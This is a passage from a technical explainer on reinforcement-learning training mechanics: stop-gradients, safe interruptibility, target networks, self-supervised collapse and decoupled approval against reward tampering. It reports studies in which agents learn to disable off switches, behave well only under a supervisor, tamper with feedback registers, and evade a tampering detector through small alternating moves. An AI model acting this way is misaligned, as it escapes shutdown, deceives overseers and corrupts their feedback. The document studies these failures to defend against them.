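Learning this takes a few attempts. Suppose that all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. On the first attempt, the next state's estimated value is still 0, so the target for investing is −1 and its estimate falls to −0.5. The agent then receives the reward of 3 and raises its estimate of the next state's value to 1.5. On the second attempt, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35, and the estimate for investing rises to about −0.08. On the third, it reaches about 0.48, and investing looks better than doing nothing. The agent has to keep exploring until then, because investing looks worse than doing nothing after the first two attempts.

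The discount factor sets how far ahead such influence earns a reward. If the 3 arrives n steps after the cost, investing is worth −1 + 3γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for delays of up to 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99 for delays of up to 109. With γ = 0, the target is −1 however soon the payoff comes. (Even so, Q-learning with zero discount can come to favour influence when past actions are correlated with present rewards.)

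Removing bootstrapping gives the same answer. An agent could wait until the end of each episode and train on the discounted total reward it received, which in the example is again −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. This target contains no value estimate, so a stop-gradient would have no effect on it, and the incentive to invest is just as strong.

The stop-gradient can make an agent more likely to steer. Suppose that, after training on the A-split example, the agent gets a single chance to give up 0.6 reward to go to B instead of C. The semi-gradient values put B 1 above C, so the agent goes to B, which is the right decision. With the residual-gradient values, the difference is only 0.5, so it doesn't. But suppose a recommender faces a similar choice, where showing a polarising article loses a click now but leads to an audience that clicks more next month. The more accurate values then make the recommender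 better at reshaping its audience.

### Q-learning and Sarsa when someone can override the agent

The stop-gradient doesn't determine which future the target describes. Two classic algorithms differ on this. Both learn *action values*, Q(s, a), the discounted total that follows from taking action a in state s. Their targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s', a') over all actions a'),

Sarsa: r + γQ(s', a'), where a' is the action that the agent actually takes next.

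If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, the two targets are equal. They differ when somebody else can change the action.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies learning agents that an operator sometimes has to stop. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

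They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. An example with γ = 0.5 shows how an agent can fail to do this. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take a reward of 1 and move to a second state. There it would choose another reward of 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action with reward 0. Without interruptions, moving is best, with a discounted total of 2 against 1.8 for always staying. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, and an agent that takes interruptions into account will stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

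Sarsa counts the operator's interruptions, because its target uses the action that the operator forced. Q-learning's target uses the best available action in the second state, whether or not the operator allowed it, so Q-learning still assigns a value of 2 to moving on. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

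These proofs assume a finite set of states, values stored in a table, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who interrupted every visit to some state from the start could prevent that exploration, so the probability of interruption must rise gradually toward 1. Indifference is also the wrong goal for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it.

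*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including safety constraints, damaged motors and supervisors who inspect the whole policy. It distinguishes two ways of avoiding such changes. An agent may steer towards states where the changes matter less, for example by disabling an off switch, or shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by behaving well only where a supervisor is looking.

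Their results for four algorithms are as follows.

- **Q-learning** converges to the optimal action values of the environment without any modification, so it has neither incentive.
- **Virtual Sarsa**, which draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, converges to the same values.
- **Empirical Sarsa**, which uses the next action as executed, converges to the values of the policy as modified, provided that a consistent solution exists. It takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it has an incentive to steer towards other states but none to disguise its policy.
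- **Evolution strategies** try out variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn more. Their objective is the reward actually received, which creates both incentives.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw adds 1 in each case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a reward of −3. The table also includes results for two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes its later movements erratic.

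| Algorithm | Behaviour under the supervisor | Usual reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters the real task and tries to exploit it | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Enters the real task and tries to exploit it | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits it | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the real task | 3 | Yes | No |

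In the supervisor environment, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the behaviour shown. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain because individual runs went back and forth between strategies.

Q-learning never learns from being caught because the update assigns the −3 to the executed action, aborting, and not to the attempted exploit. Empirical Sarsa assigns it the same way, but its target for the decision to enter the real task includes the value of aborting, so it stays in simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because they expose the flaw to the supervisor, while evolution strategies conceal it.

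The whisky result shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. An algorithm that ignores them also ignores damage to its own control over its actions, so every algorithm that left the off switch alone drank the whisky.

A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both grid worlds by choosing which action to record in each. If the training data contain the action the agent intended, Q-learning treats the agent's drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. But recording the intended action in the off-switch world would undo the agent's indifference to the switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced both environments, makes a related distinction, noting that the proposed solution for the off switch relies on overriding the agent's action instead of forcing the agent to stay in place.

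Q-learning's indifference is also limited to the effect of overrides. Its target omits that effect but includes every other consequence of reaching the next state. A Q-learning agent would still make the investment worth 1.7, and would still press the off-switch button if doing so gave a separate reward.

### Gradients through a learned world model

In the methods described so far, no gradient passes through the environment, because the agent has no formula for it. A *world model* is a network that provides one by predicting the next state and reward from the current state and action. These predictions are differentiable, so training can pass gradients from a future reward back through the predicted states to the action that led to them.

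Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, write this derivative as a sum of three terms. For a deterministic model, with a for the action and V' for the value from the next state onwards, it is

∂V/∂θ = (∂r/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + γ(∂V'/∂s')(∂s'/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + γ ∂V'/∂θ.

The first term is the action's effect on the immediate reward, and the second is its effect on later rewards through the next state. The third contains the contributions of later actions, which the same policy parameters also control.

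A stop-gradient on the predicted next state, also called *detaching* it, deletes the second term. Suppose the agent now chooses an amount a to invest. It pays a, the model predicts s' = a, and the next state is worth 3s'. The total is −a + 0.9 × 3a = 1.7a. Its derivative with respect to a is 1.7, so training increases the investment. If the programmer detaches s', the derivative is −1 and training reduces the investment. The third term still trains later actions, but if the programmer detaches every predicted state, training also adjusts each later action based only on its own immediate reward.

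A stop-gradient on V(s') in a TD target preserves the incentive to invest, because the agent compares actions by their estimated values, which already include the later reward. In this calculation, however, only the derivative through s' connects the investment to the later reward, so a stop-gradient on s' removes the incentive.

Freezing the world model is a different operation. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presents Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from trajectories predicted by a world model. The model's parameters stay fixed while the policy learns, so policy training can't change the model to make its predictions more favourable. But *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in a later version of Dreamer, gradients still flow through imagined states and actions when the parameters are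 frozen. The policy still learns to steer towards states with high predicted value.

Predicted trajectories, or *rollouts*, have to stop somewhere, so Dreamer also learns a value model by semi-gradient TD and uses it to estimate rewards beyond the end of the rollout. Hafner and colleagues describe agents that count only the rewards within a rollout as shortsighted. Suppose that an investment of 1 pays 3 after twenty steps and γ = 0.99. The investment is worth about 1.45, but a fifteen-step rollout that counts only rewards shows a loss of 1. The state at step fifteen has a value of about 2.85, and discounting this back to the start and subtracting the investment gives the full 1.45. In their experiments, adding the value model made performance less sensitive to the length of the rollout.

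This estimate can train the policy by differentiation only if gradients can flow from the final state back to the action. But a value estimate can also restore the incentive when every predicted state is detached. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, compares differentiation through the model with a policy gradient that weights each action by how far its return exceeds the expected value. A stop-gradient is applied to this weight. The policy gradient worked substantially better on Atari games, so the agent used it alone.

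In the original investment example, an agent that invests half the time has an expected return of 0.85. When it invests in a rollout, the rollout ends with a value estimate of 3 for the next state, and the return is 1.7. The weight, which is the return minus the expected return, is therefore +0.85, and training makes investing more probable without differentiating through any state. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) likewise sends no policy gradients into the world model but adds a value estimate at the end of each imagined trajectory. A designer who wanted to make such an agent short-sighted would have to remove later rewards and value estimates from the weight itself.

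## Target networks: a delayed copy as the training target

A *target network* is an older copy of the value network, which training uses to estimate the value of the next state in each target. Because the copy is older, correcting a value estimate moves its target only after a delay. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, trace the method to the deep Q-network (DQN) papers of 2013 and 2015, in which Mnih and colleagues trained a system to play Atari video games.

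### The algorithm

Call the network in training the *online network*, with parameters θ, and write θ̄ for the parameters of the target network. Training alternates between two operations:

1. Take k steps of the form θ ← θ + α(r + γV(s'; θ̄) − V(s; θ))∇V(s; θ).
2. Copy the online parameters across, so that θ̄ = θ.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary semi-gradient update. DQN has the same structure but uses the Q-learning target and computes the next state's action values with the target network.

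Some algorithms let the copy trail behind the online network instead. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule, which runs at every step:

θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄.

With τ = 0.01, the target network closes 1 percent of its gap to the online network each time.

Within a window of k steps, a given transition always has the same target, so training is ordinary regression. The targets change only at the next copy, when they incorporate whatever the online network has learned. But a DQN agent chooses its actions with the online network, so its behavior, the environment's response, and the data it collects can change at every step of the window.

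### The same end point, reached later

Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Its true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. If the estimate starts at 0 and training fits it fully between copies, it is 1 after the first round, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 after the second, and

10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

after n rounds. That is 6.5 after 10 copies and 9.9 after 50. Without a target network the estimate also ends at 10, because it stops changing only when V = 1 + 0.9V.

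Training usually fits the online network only partly before each copy. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate develops as follows.

| Steps between copies | Estimate after 100 steps | Estimate after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no target network) | 6.34 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 4.90 | 9.99 |
| 50 | 1.89 | 8.77 |

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that if the network is fully fitted before each new copy is made, the procedure is the same as fitted value iteration, which solves a new regression problem in each round. Kang concludes that target networks steady the path of the updates but "do not change their destination".

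Delaying the target doesn't help in this example because nothing in it is random or unstable. In noisier problems, a longer window can help. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) reports tabular experiments in which learning sometimes fails entirely with short windows, is fast but then levels off with medium ones, and is slow but succeeds with long ones. The paper also proves that lengthening the window geometrically during training reduces the data needed for high accuracy.

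### When freezing the target isn't enough

In the earlier example, V(s) = w and V(s') = 2w, every reward is 0, and training updates only s. If the target network holds w̄, the target for s is 0.9 × 2w̄ = 1.8w̄. Fitting this target fully sets w to 1.8w̄, and copying w into the target network makes this the new w̄. Each round multiplies w by 1.8.

A target network slows the growth. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps multiply w by about 2,200 without a target network, by 66 with a copy every 10 steps, and by 3.2 with a copy every 50. But w still grows without limit as long as the copying continues.

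The choice of states to update causes the divergence. Suppose s' leads back to itself and training updates it too. Then both the ordinary semi-gradient with small steps and full fitting between copies converge if fewer than a third of the updates are at s, and diverge if more than a third are. Kang gives a similar example with γ = 0.99 and 99 percent of the data from the first state, and notes that a target network doesn't prevent the divergence.

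Freezing the target can even cause divergence. If V(s') is −2w instead of 2w, an ordinary semi-gradient step multiplies w by 0.72, so w shrinks to zero. If the target network is updated only every 50 steps, each 50-step period multiplies w by about −1.79, so w alternates in sign and grows in magnitude.

Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, combine a target network with a cap on its estimates. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cap is 1/(1 − γ), because no true value can exceed that. They prove that the combination stabilizes Q-learning with linear values, provided that the data keep covering every state and action. But their error bound includes a term for how poorly the chosen features fit, and that term can be large. In the example with w and 2w, the cap is 10. Starting from w = 1, full fitting takes w to 1.8, 3.24,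 5.83 and then 9. The cap stops the divergence there, but the state's true value is 0.

### When a longer window helps

Fellows and colleagues explain why target networks often stabilize training. They treat all the training steps between one copy and the next as a single update to the target parameters, with the online parameters as only intermediate results, and conclude that training really optimizes the target network.

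Their analysis uses *Jacobians*, matrices that record how an update responds to small changes in the parameters. Let H measure how strongly the update pulls the online parameters towards a fixed target, and let J measure how strongly the update responds when the target parameters change. Near the solution, the two procedures are stable under different conditions:

- **Without a target network**, and with small steps, the eigenvalues of J − H must be negative (or have negative real parts). Roughly, the pull towards the target must outweigh the target's own movement.
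- **With full fitting between copies**, the matrix H⁻¹J must have a norm below 1, since each round multiplies the error by it.

With a single parameter, H and J are numbers. In the example with w and 2w, H = 1 and J = 1.8. Both conditions fail, because J − H is 0.8 and H⁻¹J is 1.8. With several parameters, one condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose states A and B have separate values u and v. Both lead to a third state valued at 2(u − v), and every reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, A and B share the target 1.8(u − v). Training updates only these two states and visits A ten times as often as B, so an average step moves u 10 percent of the way to the target and v only 1 percent. Without a target network, u and v diverge. If a target network holds the target fixed until u and v both reach it, the first round makes them equal. The next target is therefore 0, and the second round sets both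 to 0, which is their correct value.

The interval between copies has to be long enough for v to catch up. In this example, copying every 10 steps diverges, but copying every 100 steps converges. Fellows and colleagues found the same pattern in Baird's counterexample, a standard problem in which ordinary TD learning diverges even though the network can represent the true values exactly. At a fixed step size of 0.01, training diverged with 1, 5 or 10 steps between copies and converged with 500 or more.

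They also bound the factor by which a window can multiply the expected error, apart from noise. Write F for the largest factor from full fitting, T for the largest factor from one ordinary TD step, and c for the fraction of the fitting error that remains after each step within a window. The bound is

cᵏ⁻¹T + (1 + cᵏ⁻¹)F.

As k grows, this bound falls towards F. With the paper's illustrative values of F = 0.85 and T = 1.5, and with c = 0.9, it drops below 1 at k = 28. If F is 1 or more, no window is long enough to guarantee convergence.

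The benefit of a target network depends on the step size. Classical convergence proofs let the step size shrink towards zero, so the online parameters barely move within a window. Taking k steps towards a frozen target is then almost the same as taking k ordinary semi-gradient steps, and the target network no longer helps. With a fixed step size it can help, but random noise keeps the parameters moving around the solution, though a smaller step size reduces this movement. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, linear Q-learning with a constant step size converges if the window is long enough or the moving average is slow enough.

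Fellows and colleagues also add regularization, chiefly a penalty for moving the online parameters away from the target parameters. The penalty is zero when the two are equal, so it doesn't change the solution. They prove that there is always a setting of the regularizer that makes H⁻¹J small enough. They argue that target networks can therefore overcome the *deadly triad*, the unstable combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and data from another policy.

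That claim seems too strong. In the example with w and 2w, a penalty of strength ρ changes the factor per round from 1.8 to (1.8 + ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is above 1 for every positive ρ. Their full regularizer also has a term that swaps the roles of the online and target parameters, but in this example that term brings the factor below 1 only at settings where the fitting within each window diverges. Their convergence theorem excludes those settings.

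### What the delay does to incentives

A target network does not change which future states are worth reaching. In the earlier example, an agent can invest by accepting a reward of −1 now to reach a state that brings a reward of 3. If the target network starts with every value at zero, the agent learns in the first window that investing is worth −1 and that the next state is worth 3. After one copy, the target for investing is 1.7, the same as without a target network. If the reward of 3 arrives ten steps after the investment, it takes ten copies for that reward to affect the decision, even if the network fully fits its targets in each window.

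In this example the agent is short-sighted during the first window because the target network values every future equally. It would stay short-sighted if the designer never copied the parameters. But if the designer froze the target network after a few copies, the network would already hold estimates of which states are good, and the agent would keep steering towards those states.

The incentive to invest is *revealed* in the sense of Krueger and colleagues, since the agent learns to invest given enough training. Someone who tested the agent during an early window could mistake the delay for a missing incentive. A recommender could likewise ignore its effect on next month's audience at first, and begin to exploit it after more copies. (Developers who freeze a reward model between training rounds create a similar delay.)

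Pleiss and colleagues measured how the online network moves between copies on four simplified Atari games. In 97.8 percent of snapshots, its parameters were closer than the current target network's to those of the next target network. This is expected, since the online network becomes the next target network, but it shows that training moves fairly steadily towards the next copy. They use this in a method that trains preferentially on transitions where the two networks' targets agree, which raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38 percent.

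### Targets that the learner could make trivial

Stop-gradients and delayed copies serve a different purpose in *self-supervised learning*, which trains networks on unlabeled data. BYOL and SimSiam, two self-supervised methods for images, start with two altered versions of a picture, such as different crops. An *encoder* network turns each version into a list of numbers, and a second network, the *predictor*, tries to predict one list from the other. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it could eliminate the error by giving every picture the same list. This failure, called *representational collapse*, would make the lists useless for telling pictures apart.

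SimSiam puts a stop-gradient on the target list. BYOL does too, and also computes that list with a moving-average copy of the encoder.

A one-dimensional example shows what the stop-gradient changes. Let x and y be two versions of a data point, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8. The encoder multiplies its input by a, the predictor multiplies by b, and the loss is ½(bax − ay)². The full gradient with respect to a is a(bx − y)². The squared factor is never negative, so training always shrinks a towards zero. With a stop-gradient on the target ay, the average gradient is (b² − 0.8b)a. At b = 0.5 this is −0.15a, compared with 0.45a for the full gradient, so training moves a away from zero.

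In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) prove that in linear networks, removing the stop-gradient drives the encoder's weights to zero under a mild condition. Removing the predictor also causes collapse.

The moving average matters less. With a simple linear predictor, BYOL's representations gave 74.5 percent accuracy on an image classification task with the moving average and 72.9 percent without it. But when Tian and colleagues forced the predictor's weight matrix to be symmetric, removing the moving average reduced accuracy from 75.1 to 36.6 percent.

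The collapsed solution still exists with a stop-gradient, at least in linear networks. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 simulations of a small linear model with random settings. The weights collapsed to zero in 18.0 percent of runs with a stop-gradient alone and in 7.2 percent with a moving average. The stop-gradient removes the reward for making the targets easier, but the model also has a penalty on large weights. Once the weights are close to zero, this penalty outweighs the learning signal and shrinks them to zero.

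For nonlinear networks, Ponce and colleagues prove that if either method converges, the result is generally not a collapsed solution. They also prove that neither method generally minimizes any smooth function, so there is no single loss we could inspect to see what training favors. In their video experiment, neither method had converged after 300,000 steps. Classification accuracy eventually fell with the stop-gradient alone and leveled off with the moving average.

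### Deep reinforcement learning without target networks

If a target network only affects speed and stability, other stabilizers should work in its place. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a form of Q-learning without a target network or a large store of past experience. It relies on LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network, along with a penalty on large weights and many parallel copies of the environment. On Atari it ran 50 times as fast as a traditional DQN setup.

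*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and lists the *λ-return* as another of PQN's stabilizers. This target relies more on observed rewards and less on value estimates as λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, it is the full return to the end of the episode.

In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing the target network reduces performance. They then tried keeping a frozen copy of only the last layer and sharing the remaining layers with the online network. Their full method has a chain of such output layers, each trained towards targets from the one before. The table compares average performance during training with that of the same algorithm using a full target network.

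| Setting | No target network | Frozen last layer, with chain |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, plain DQN | 60% lower | 15% lower |
| Atari, DQN with LayerNorm | 10% lower | 6% higher |
| Atari, learning from recorded data | 26% lower | 6% lower |

On plain DQN, freezing a single last layer without the longer chain cut the performance loss from 60 to 18 percent. On hard simulated robot-control tasks, it eliminated the loss and used 49 percent fewer parameters than the version with a full target network. With a small language model playing Wordle, the method beat the full target network by more than 5 percent.

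The targets in all these versions still include the value of the next state, so the learner has the same incentive to influence future states as with a full target network.

Most value-based systems still use a target network. Pleiss and colleagues call target networks the "de facto standard", and Vincent and colleagues cite two methods that were designed to work without one but later performed better with one.

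## Decoupled approval: scoring an action that was not taken

Semi-gradients and target networks change how an agent learns from its rewards, but an agent that can alter its reward signal can still learn to do so under either method. Uesato and colleagues ask how to train an agent when it can influence every channel through which people tell it what they want.

The paper's example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training it to maximize reported satisfaction rewards helpful behavior, but also rewards changing the user so that they give higher ratings or want simpler things. Rohin Shah gives a cruder version in the Alignment Newsletter, in which the ratings are stored in a file and the assistant overwrites them with top marks.

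*Decoupled approval* trains the agent on feedback about an action it may not have taken. The agent chooses one action to carry out and independently chooses one to ask about. If the action it carries out inflates the feedback, the inflation reinforces whichever action the agent asked about.

### Corrupt feedback

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the agent receives the true reward. *REALab* (2020), a companion paper, points out that this may be unrealistic when an agent can affect its supervisors or the program that computes its reward. It replaces the standard model with a *corrupt-feedback* Markov decision process, in which each step runs as follows:

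1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which specifies what it wants feedback on.
2. The world moves to a new state s', which depends on a.
3. The user gives true feedback δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives c(s', k, δ(s, k)), where c is the *corruption function*.

The agent can influence the feedback it receives because c depends on s', and s' depends on its action.

Uesato and colleagues use approval as the feedback. A query is a possible action, and δ(s, k) is higher the more the user would like the agent to take action k in state s. Approval reflects an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest approval at each step, and training can use a discount factor of zero. The zero discount factor removes the across-step path but leaves the within-step path.

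No algorithm can learn from feedback that is corrupted in arbitrary ways. If the corruption replaces every score with the same number, for example, the scores contain no information about what the user wants. The theory therefore assumes *additive, query-independent* corruption:

observed feedback = δ(s, k) + b(s').

The added amount b(s') can depend on the state the agent's action led to, but not on which action the agent asked about. A button that adds 10 points to whatever score the user enters fits this description. So does lasting damage that shifts all later scores by a constant, because the damage is part of every later state.

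### The algorithm and why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval repeats five operations:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and separately draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, which leads to s'.
4. Receive the observed feedback on k, which is δ(s, k) + b(s').
5. Update the policy's parameters: θ ← θ + α × (observed feedback) × ∇log π(k|s).

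Here π(k|s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and ∇log π(k|s) is the change in parameters that makes k more likely. A high score therefore makes the queried action more likely, whether or not the agent took it. The draws of k and a can coincide by chance, but if the program always sets k = a, the algorithm becomes ordinary approval training.

Ordinary approval training rewards tampering because of a general property of policy gradients. For any quantity g(a) that depends on the action, the average of g(a)∇log π(a|s) equals the gradient of the average of g(a). Substituting the observed feedback for g(a) gives

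average update direction = ∇(average of δ(s, a)) + ∇(average of b(s')).

The second term makes actions more likely if they increase the corruption.

With a separate query, b(s') depends on a but not on k. The average of a product of two independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average update direction becomes

∇(average of δ(s, k)) + (average of b(s')) × (average of ∇log π(k|s)).

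The last factor is the sum over all k of π(k|s)∇log π(k|s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k|s). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and only the gradient of true approval is left.

This is the same average update that would result from maximizing

average of δ(s, k) + sg(average of b(s')).

A programmer couldn't write that stop-gradient directly, because the program receives only the sum of approval and corruption. A stop-gradient on the whole sum wouldn't help either, because a policy gradient already treats the feedback as a constant.

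Uesato and colleagues compare their method with an impractical one, in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. Because the score comes first, the action can't corrupt it. Independent sampling gives similar protection on average without making the agent wait. When announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described decoupled approval as closely related to *counterfactual oracles*, a proposal that Stuart Armstrong developed with Xavier O'Rourke. Such an oracle never trains on feedback about an answer that its supervisor has seen, so a forecast of a bank run would count towards its score only if nobody had read it.

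### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent can either work or press a button. The user's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but taking the press action adds 10 to the feedback. The observed feedback is then as follows.

| Action taken | Feedback if the query is "work" | Feedback if the query is "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training, the agent always asks about the action it took, so it sees only a score of 1 for working and 10 for pressing. When the action it asks about is chosen separately, all four combinations of action taken and action asked about occur. Whichever action the agent takes, the feedback for "work" is 1 higher than the feedback for "press".

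Let p be the probability of pressing. In ordinary approval training, the average observed feedback is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p.

Its slope in p is +9, so training makes pressing more likely. With decoupling, the average observed feedback is still (1 − p) + 10p, but the 10p comes from the action taken, and the update credits only the query. Training therefore follows a slope of −1, and pressing becomes less likely.

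In Krueger and colleagues' terms, decoupling hides the incentive to press from the learner but does not remove it, because an agent that always pressed would receive a score of 10.

Decoupling adds noise to the slope estimate that a real stop-gradient would avoid. At p = 0.5, the estimate from a single step is −2, 0, −22 or 20, each with probability one quarter. These average to −1, but without the corruption the estimate would always be −2 or 0. The corruption cancels only over many steps, and larger corruptions require more steps.

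Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled policy gradient chose the approved action more than 80 percent of the time in 95 of the runs, and the ordinary version did so in none. In the other five decoupled runs, the agent started with such a strong preference for the corrupting action that it hardly explored. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions, where the corruptions were larger than the rewards. The decoupled agent earned at least 80 percent of the approver's own return in all of these problems, and ordinary approval training did so in 35 percent.

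### What the proofs cover

The identity describes the average update, and therefore the update incentive. For a policy that mixes two fixed policies in an adjustable proportion, Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected step never lowers true approval. For a neural network, the average update is still the one that uncorrupted approval would give, but they have no proof that training reaches the best policy. Ordinary policy gradients with uncorrupted feedback also lack this guarantee.

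The Q-learning version of decoupled approval keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the feedback for each query k in state s and moves it towards the observed score. The estimates can be wrong because they include the corruption. But the difference between any two estimates in the same state provably converges to the difference in true approval, so the action with the highest estimate is eventually the one the user prefers. In the two-action example, the estimate for working ends up 1 higher than the estimate for pressing. The algorithm favored working more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, while ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none.

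The proof requires larger updates for queries that the policy rarely makes. Without this weighting, the algorithm can learn to tamper, because actions and queries become correlated during training.

### The REALab experiment

*REALab* also introduces a simulated 3D world where feedback has a physical location. A *register* stores a number as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading that follows.

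Uesato and colleagues mainly tested their agents on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point lie around a large room, and a large apple worth 10 points lies behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

A neural network trained on the same task with secure rewards replaced the human supervisor. Its approval of an action was the action's estimated value minus the average over all actions. The network did not penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.0. The results below are averages over two training runs per agent, with 5,000 test episodes, and the return is the true number of points.

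| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained with the decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often.

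Most of the reduction in tampering came with the switch from standard reinforcement learning to approval, before decoupling was added. With policy gradients, the share of episodes with tampering fell by 60 percentage points after the switch and by another 12 with decoupling. For Q-learning, the reductions were 52 and 14 points. Myopia probably explains much of the larger drop, since a myopic agent has no reason to seek out a register. The approval agents typically gathered apples until their route took them near a register, threw it to raise their score, and then went back to the apples. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of myopia, because the approval agents also learned from a network that could already solve the task, while the standard agent learned only from rewards.

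The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner, because only the choice of query differs (and, for Q-learning, the weights that go with it). The sample is still small, with two runs per agent, although tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for all the approval agents. Decoupling barely changed the policy gradient's return, which rose from 13.4 to 13.7, since an agent that throws a register and then finishes the task loses little return.

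Myopic agents tamper more in some tasks than in others. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68 percent of episodes and both ordinary approval agents in 1 percent, so decoupling had almost no tampering left to remove. The approver in that task had learned to avoid tampering, which may also explain the low rate. Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to matter more when people approve high-level actions, such as instructions to another controller. One such action could set off a long sequence of movements that ends in tampering, so even a myopic agent could learn to choose it.

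Punishing tampering can instead teach an agent to evade detection. The tampering detector caught every tampering episode in a test on a separate agent. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one slightly at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognizing tampering, so there is no detector to evade.

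### When an action inflates its own score

The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose that pressing the button now adds 10 points only to the feedback about pressing. A query about working always scores 1. A query about pressing scores 10 if the agent also took the press action, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 10p. The slope that decoupled training follows is

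10p − 1.

If the agent presses less than 10 percent of the time, training makes pressing rarer. Above 10 percent, training makes it more common, until the agent nearly always presses. Decoupling therefore works in this example only if the agent rarely tampers at the start.

Differentiating (1 − p) + 10p × sg(p) gives the same slope. As in the earlier product x · sg(x), the stop-gradient covers only one of the two factors. It blocks the credit for taking the action that corrupts the feedback, but not for asking about the action that benefits from the corruption.

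Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee might still hold with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave this for future work. They suspect that something like this happened in REALab, where their assumption about corruption doesn't strictly hold. A designer could also make tampering difficult at the start of training, so the policy begins on the safe side of the threshold.

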